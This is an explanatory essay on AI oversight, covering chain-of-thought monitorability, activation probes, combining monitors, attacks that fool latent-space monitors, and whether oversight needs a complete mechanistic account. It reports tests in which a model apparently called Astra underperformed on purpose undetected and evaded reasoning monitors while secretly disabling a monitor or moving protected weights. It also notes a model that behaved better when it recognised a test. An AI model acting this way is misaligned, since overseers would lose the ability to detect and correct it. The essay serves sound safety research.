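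Astra's ability to control its reasoning doesn't mean that it hides its reasoning in ordinary use. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) studied 12 models and found that the link between controlling reasoning and being hard to monitor depends on the instruction and the monitoring test. OpenAI treats control as an early warning, and most of its evidence of evasion comes from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitors. In those tests, Astra could do badly on purpose without being caught, even by monitors designed to detect sandbagging. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning needed for a hard task inside unrelated text, so a monitor would still have something to read if a harmful task required written reasoning.

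Fewer tasks now require written reasoning. With it switched off, Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models could. UK government testers suggested that the length of task it can manage this way, measured by how long people take, may have grown about tenfold. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

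Nobody has fully explained the change. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways models can become harder to monitor, including graders accidentally seeing the reasoning and models doing more of their reasoning in activations. It adds one more cause, training with rewards that don't match what the developers wanted. Training a model against any monitor, including a probe, can also weaken that monitor, because the model may learn to hide the signal while keeping the behaviour.

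OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise Astra's reasoning directly. It also doubts that the increase in control came from Astra's new design, a looped transformer, which passes its vectors through some of the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing each token. According to Fortune (2026), outside experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning.

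OpenAI says it will not accept a decline in monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model is aligned. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish a separate indicator for each of five conditions that chain-of-thought monitoring depends on. If several conditions deteriorated together, outsiders could see where monitoring had first failed.

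### When does a second monitor help?

An ideal activation monitor would do at least as well as an ideal reader of the text, because a model processes its own reasoning as it writes, so its activations contain the information in the text and much more. But a linear probe is far from ideal, since it can use only what a single weighted sum picks up at each token, while a language model reading the text can follow an argument over several pages. The results from Gemini reflect this difference. They do not show whether a probe or a language model would be better at catching a model's own sabotage, and a fair test would have to run both on the same attempts.

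Developers can monitor both a model's activations and what it writes. A second monitor, with the same 99% sensitivity and 1% false-alarm rate, could check only the 10,098 alarms from the first. If the two make mistakes independently, the second will confirm 98 of the 99 real cases and only 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so about half of the confirmed alarms will be right. If it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it will confirm every alarm and add nothing. If two independent monitors instead check every case, and developers raise an alarm when either one flags it, they will catch nearly all 100 real cases but get about 19,900 false alarms.

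Kramár and colleagues used a probe as the first of two monitors. It cleared prompts with very low scores, flagged those with very high scores and sent the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, so the two must have made some different mistakes. Google has since put probes based on this research into public versions of Gemini.

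*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) gives a formal condition for when reading the reasoning can help. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning and O the output. The reasoning can tell a monitor more than the prompt does only if

I(Z; O | X) > 0,

where the left side measures how much Z reveals about O once X is known. Suppose that on a certain prompt, a model repairs a bug half the time and writes special cases for the checks the other half. If its reasoning mentions special cases whenever it writes them, and never otherwise, the quantity is one bit. If the reasoning reads the same either way, it is zero.

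In this model, the property the monitor is looking for depends only on the prompt and the output, so an ideal monitor that had read both would learn nothing more about it from reading the reasoning. Real monitors can still benefit, because the reasoning may point to the one line of code that matters in a long program. They also benefit when the output doesn't settle the question, as with a wrong answer that may or may not be deliberate.

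OpenAI's sabotage tests show that combining sources helps when the harm lies in a model's actions. OpenAI told Astra to complete a coding task while secretly doing something else, such as disabling a monitor or transferring protected weights. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at getting past monitors that read only a model's reasoning. Monitors with access to its actions caught far more, and almost nothing escaped a sensitive monitor that read the whole record, though its designers accepted many false alarms. OpenAI's working system, which decides when to page the security team, sometimes failed to give the sabotage its highest priority.

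Neither activations nor text may be enough to catch a model that deliberately fails a test without writing anything revealing. Activation monitors have the most to add in such cases, and OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating. At Anthropic, Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that the prospect of models doing more of their thinking without writing it down makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that read activations. An imperfect activation monitor can still be useful alongside a text monitor if it catches cases the text monitor misses. Developers can measure this by planting misbehaviour and counting how many cases each monitor catches alone and how many both miss.

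## Does oversight need a complete mechanistic account?

Tests, audits and monitors can reveal problems in a model, but they can't show that it has none. Some researchers therefore think people will need a complete account of how a very capable system works before they can rely on it. Others think such an account is unattainable, or that oversight doesn't need one.

### Showing that a danger is absent

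Behavioural tests can show that a model is able to deceive, but they can't rule out deception, however many honest answers the model gives, because it might deceive only when more is at stake. With a complete mechanistic account, overseers could in principle check whether any step of the model's computation amounted to deception. This seems most important for highly capable systems, which could learn to say whatever their overseers wanted to hear. It seems much harder for them to disguise their internal processing as well.

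In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) rejects this argument, which he used to believe. He calls it an isolated demand for rigour, because its supporters hold behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. He asks how a researcher who found no deception circuit could know that they hadn't missed one, and whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model.

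Barez and colleagues describe a safety team that checks the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behaviour and finds none that causes deception. The team could still be wrong, because a feature with a harmless description may contribute to deception. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much they examined, for example that they found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores.

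A tool that detects only some of a model's concepts can still be a good monitor. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast in July 2025, writes that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people "muddle through" if they also use other techniques. Suppose a harmful plan uses one detectable concept five times, and the tool has an independent 10% chance of missing each use. It will miss all five in only one such plan in 100,000. But if the plan depends on one of the 10% of concepts that the tool can't detect, the tool will miss it every time. Finding nothing would therefore be weak evidence that no harmful plan exists.

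One commenter on Nanda's post suggested that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could avoid this problem by running only the part they understood, leaving out the rest and any deception hidden in it. Another agreed in principle but knew of no explanation that accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the small part of a model it covered. A third reply was that many individually sensible rules might do something unexpected when combined.

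Finding one internal pattern behind a behaviour doesn't rule out others. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), Bailey and colleagues searched for attacks that make a model produce harmful text while its activations look harmless to monitors. In some cases, the share of attacks a monitor caught fell from 100% to 0%, while 90% of the attacks still worked. A complete account would have to cover every internal pattern that can produce the harmful text, including patterns the model never uses on ordinary inputs.

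### Proving a minimum accuracy

Mathematical proof is the strictest test of whether knowing a mechanism can establish that something is absent. A proof that a network is right on at least 98% of inputs guarantees that it is wrong on at most 2%, including inputs nobody has tried. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives proofs of this kind for small transformers that pick the largest number in a list.

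In the main experiments, each network takes a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. It has one layer, with a single attention head and no MLP. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists, so a computer can measure a network's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. This requires no understanding of the network, but every extra number in the list multiplies the number of cases by 64.

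The mechanism allows a shorter proof. At the final position, the head attends more to larger numbers, so the largest gets most of the attention, and the head copies it to the output. Take the lists in which 50 appears once and the other three numbers are 45 or less. From the weights that control attention, a researcher might show that 50 always gets at least 90% of it. From the weights that do the copying, they might show that full attention to 50 would put its score at least 10 points above any rival's, and that full attention to another number would put it at most 20 points below. Leaving aside some smaller terms, the score for 50 must then beat every rival's by at least

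0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.

This one calculation covers 389,344 lists.

If the second-largest number is 49, the head may divide its attention more evenly, and the guaranteed margin may fall below zero. The network might still answer correctly, but the researcher can't prove it this way, so they have to count those lists as possible failures. A shorter proof therefore tends to guarantee a lower accuracy than the network has.

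Running the network on every list proved an average accuracy of about 99.9%. A shorter proof used the mechanism to group the lists, so that the work grew with 64³ and not with the number of lists, and it guaranteed about 98%. The best of the even shorter proofs guaranteed about 83%. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism. More faithful accounts of the mechanism also gave tighter guarantees, so the method can test an explanation as well as a network.

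Guarantees are hard to prove for larger networks mainly because of what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. An explanation replaces a table of weights with a simpler pattern, leaving a small remainder that looks like noise. In practice, most of this noise cancels out, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all the errors have the same sign. For 100 independent errors of size 0.01, the typical total is about 0.1, while the worst is 1. If each of ten further layers could double the error, the worst case would grow about a thousandfold, and the guarantee would be too loose to be useful.

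Later work has extended the method, though only to other small networks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, for example, wrote proofs for networks that combine permutations. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied a network that uses the Pizza procedure and has an MLP, which the networks for picking the largest number lacked. They found that the MLP's neurons together approximate the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one thin rectangle. This let them bound the error in the MLP's output without running it on every pair of numbers.

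Even a proof method that worked on large models would need a precise statement to prove, such as "the output is the largest of the four inputs". Nobody has an equally precise definition of deceiving a user, and a proof about the wrong definition would give false reassurance.

### Estimates in place of proofs

A less demanding approach uses the mechanism to estimate how often a failure will happen, without proving a limit on that rate. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, hopes to do this. Researchers would record structure as it forms during a model's training and use it to improve an estimator that works from the model's computation, not from samples of its output. Given a description of the inputs the model will receive, the estimator would give the probability of a catastrophic failure, and developers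 would then train the model to reduce that probability.

Suppose a model fails only when two internal conditions hold at once, and each holds on one input in 100,000. If the conditions are independent, the model will fail on one input in 10 billion. Testers could measure how often each condition holds with a few million inputs, whereas ruling out a higher failure rate by testing alone would take about 30 billion trials without a failure. But if the conditions always occur together, the model will fail on one input in 100,000, so the estimate is only as reliable as the researchers' knowledge of how the conditions are related.

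Winer says the main advantage of this approach is that researchers would not need even one example of the catastrophic behaviour. It addresses the absence argument more directly than searching for suspicious features, because it requires estimating a probability rather than listing everything in the model. For now it is a research plan, and some of the methods it depends on don't exist yet.

### Can anyone explain a large network briefly?

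In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that a large network is a complex system, so researchers should not expect a complete account of it that is short enough for a person to understand. They recommend studying it from the top down, starting with patterns across many activations that correspond to behaviour, rather than with individual neurons and circuits.

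PaLM 2's 340 billion weights would take up 680 gigabytes at two bytes each, while the text of a 300-page book takes up less than one megabyte. A complete account of a model might still be much smaller than its weights, because a short rule can replace a huge table, as it does in the carrying machine. Unrelated facts are harder to compress. No rule gives the capital of every country, so a complete account of a model that can output them all would have to include the list. But an overseer may only need to know how the model uses such facts, and an account of that could be much shorter.

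Attempts to find short explanations in large models have had mixed results. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, chooses a letter in multiple-choice questions. They found the attention heads responsible and a simple account of what they do, which is to look for an option's place in the list. This account only partly explained the heads' behaviour when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with other labels.

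Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse transformers, defends the larger goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares mechanistic understanding to a debugger, which lets a programmer see what a program is doing instead of guessing from its output. That would be most valuable when two explanations, such as honesty and scheming, predict the same behaviour. He also thinks researchers can measure their progress, and Barez and colleagues summarise two of his standards. A feature's description should predict when the feature is active, and a circuit should be both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, with no loss of performance.

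The circuits in the sparse transformers were much smaller than those in ordinary networks, which partly answers Hendrycks and Hiscott, but these models cost too much to train to replace the ones people use. Gao accepts that current tools fall far short of a complete account. His case depends on how far the tools will improve, and results from small networks provide little evidence about that.

Another reply is that the explanation doesn't have to be short if AI systems read it. Nanda says he can't predict what "thousands of years of mech interp geniuses in a data center" would achieve, and suggests that they might inspect every feature in a model one by one. He makes this exception to his general pessimism because he thinks such systems may well arrive before any far more intelligent than people.

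People would still need some way to check the work. Barez and colleagues warn that an AI system that explains features can repeat the same mistake across all of them, and suggest that human experts check a random sample, perhaps 5%. A sample like that can catch common mistakes, but if only one explanation in a million hides a dangerous mechanism, the sample has a 95% chance of missing it. Formal proofs would avoid this problem, because a simple program can check a proof regardless of who or what wrote it. Automated research may therefore make compact proofs more useful, if it can also overcome the accumulating errors.

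### Aspirin, aircraft and heart drugs

People often rely on things whose workings they don't understand. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation. They knew from experience what it did and what dose was safe. One view is that good evidence about an AI system's behaviour should likewise be enough for oversight.

Medicine also shows that knowing only part of a mechanism can mislead. After a heart attack, patients with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die. Doctors in the 1980s had drugs that suppressed those beats, and had good reason to expect that the drugs would save lives. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of the 755 patients taking two of these drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. The drugs acted on the irregular beats as expected but also had a fatal effect that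 the mechanistic account left out, and only the trial, which amounted to a behavioural test, revealed it.

Tests can fail in the same way. Two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, crashed fatally in 1954 when their cabins broke apart in flight. In earlier tests, a section of cabin had survived more than ten times as many pressurisations as either aircraft. Investigators found that engineers had first put the test section under unusually high pressure, which the aircraft in service had not undergone. This had made the metal around its windows more resistant to cracking. Nobody had thought the difference mattered, and explaining its effect required an understanding of metal fatigue.

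The comparison with aspirin works best when trial participants resemble later patients and doctors can notice harm and stop the treatment before the harm spreads. Much ordinary use of AI is like this. For example, a company can test a translation system on typical documents, and users can report bad translations.

The comparison with aspirin works less well for a model that acts with little supervision or could cause irreversible harm. Aspirin doesn't change in a trial, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised its tests and behaved better in them. Developers also replace their models every few months, so nobody gains decades of experience with one, and a flaw can affect every copy at once. These differences are good reasons to want more than behavioural evidence, but they don't show that the extra evidence must be a complete mechanism. A better-disguised test or a reliable internal signal might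 also help.

### Changes of plan at the laboratories

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a goal that by 2027 interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems". He compared the methods he had in mind to a brain scan, which doctors can use to find many diseases without knowing how the whole brain works. Even this ambitious goal therefore didn't require a complete account. Nanda's post was partly a reply to Amodei. Nanda first presented him as claiming that interpretability was the only reliable way to detect deception, then corrected this because Amodei's claim was weaker.

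In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Much of the team's work in 2024 had been on sparse autoencoders. The team had made the autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately for a given number of active features, but didn't know how small the error had to be for the features to be useful. It learned more from practical tasks, such as the test in which probes built on the autoencoders' readable features did worse than ordinary probes on unfamiliar inputs.

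The team now starts from a goal that matters for safety and chooses a "proxy task", something measurable on today's models that should show progress towards the goal. For open-ended exploration, it aims to find out within about two weeks whether an idea is promising. A proxy task can also mislead. The team's example is a lie detector that responds only when a model openly says it should lie, which would do well on a test full of such admissions but fail on real deception.

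The team says that complete reverse-engineering still seems far away, and that more researchers should work on problems where partial understanding can already help. It does not say that the more ambitious work is useless or should stop.

Anthropic's interpretability team changed direction more gradually. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that over the past year the team had moved from trying to understand networks fully towards work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models' thinking at other levels of detail. One reason was that full explanation had proved difficult. Another was that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to catch misbehaviour and investigate its causes.

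The change makes Amodei's goal look distant, at least in its original form. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems based on tools that translate activations into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Few people would say that they can "reliably detect most model problems", as that goal requires.

Some in the industry are still interested in more detailed explanations. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in research by Cammarata, who argues that most neurons are readable.

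Barez and colleagues are cautious about both kinds of programme. They write that many studies make the "largely untested" assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer. They are pointing to missing evidence, not claiming that the assumption is false. The audits in which neuron readings helped find planted flaws partly test it, but finding a planted flaw does not by itself make a deployed model safer. Barez and colleagues also ask whether people could do each task just as well without interpretability, which researchers often haven't checked.

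### Disagreements about facts and about goals

Some of these disputes are factual, and further research could settle them. Examples are whether large networks have explanations much shorter than their weights, and whether automated researchers will find accurate ones. DeepMind's result on readable features shows how evidence can change people's minds, but it counts against one popular method, and a better one might still do what the team had hoped.

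Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts, because people want different levels of assurance. Nanda suggests a "highly reliable" safeguard might have a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and he expects neither behavioural tests nor interpretability to reach that level for systems far more intelligent than people. He still wants to combine imperfect methods, particularly for the less powerful systems likely to come first. Someone who thinks developers need near-certainty of safety before building the more powerful systems could accept all his evidence and conclude that they should wait.

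Barez and colleagues describe a "complete understanding" trap, in which developers delay useful systems while waiting for an explanation that may never arrive, and miss what they could have learned from using them. They favour practical thresholds for most systems, with exceptions where the stakes are high. How much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk is a value judgement that knowing more about neural networks won't settle.

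The purpose of the evidence also matters. One commenter on Nanda's post wanted to convince other people that a model was deceptive, and doubted that internal evidence would persuade them. Another thought it might be enough to know whether deception was high and rising from one generation of models to the next, or low and falling. That would require a dependable measurement of deception, but not a complete list of a model's mechanisms.

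People also disagree about how science makes progress. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and that researchers who consider only plans with a visible payoff may miss the most important discoveries. The DeepMind team accepts that this might be true and that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but it thinks too many already do because they find such work more appealing.

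*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a related criticism of how the field measures success. If every method has to beat a simple behavioural one at a practical task, researchers will drop losing methods that might have taught them more about the network. This is a risk for anyone whose goal is understanding, but the comparison is the right one for a developer who has to choose a monitor this month.
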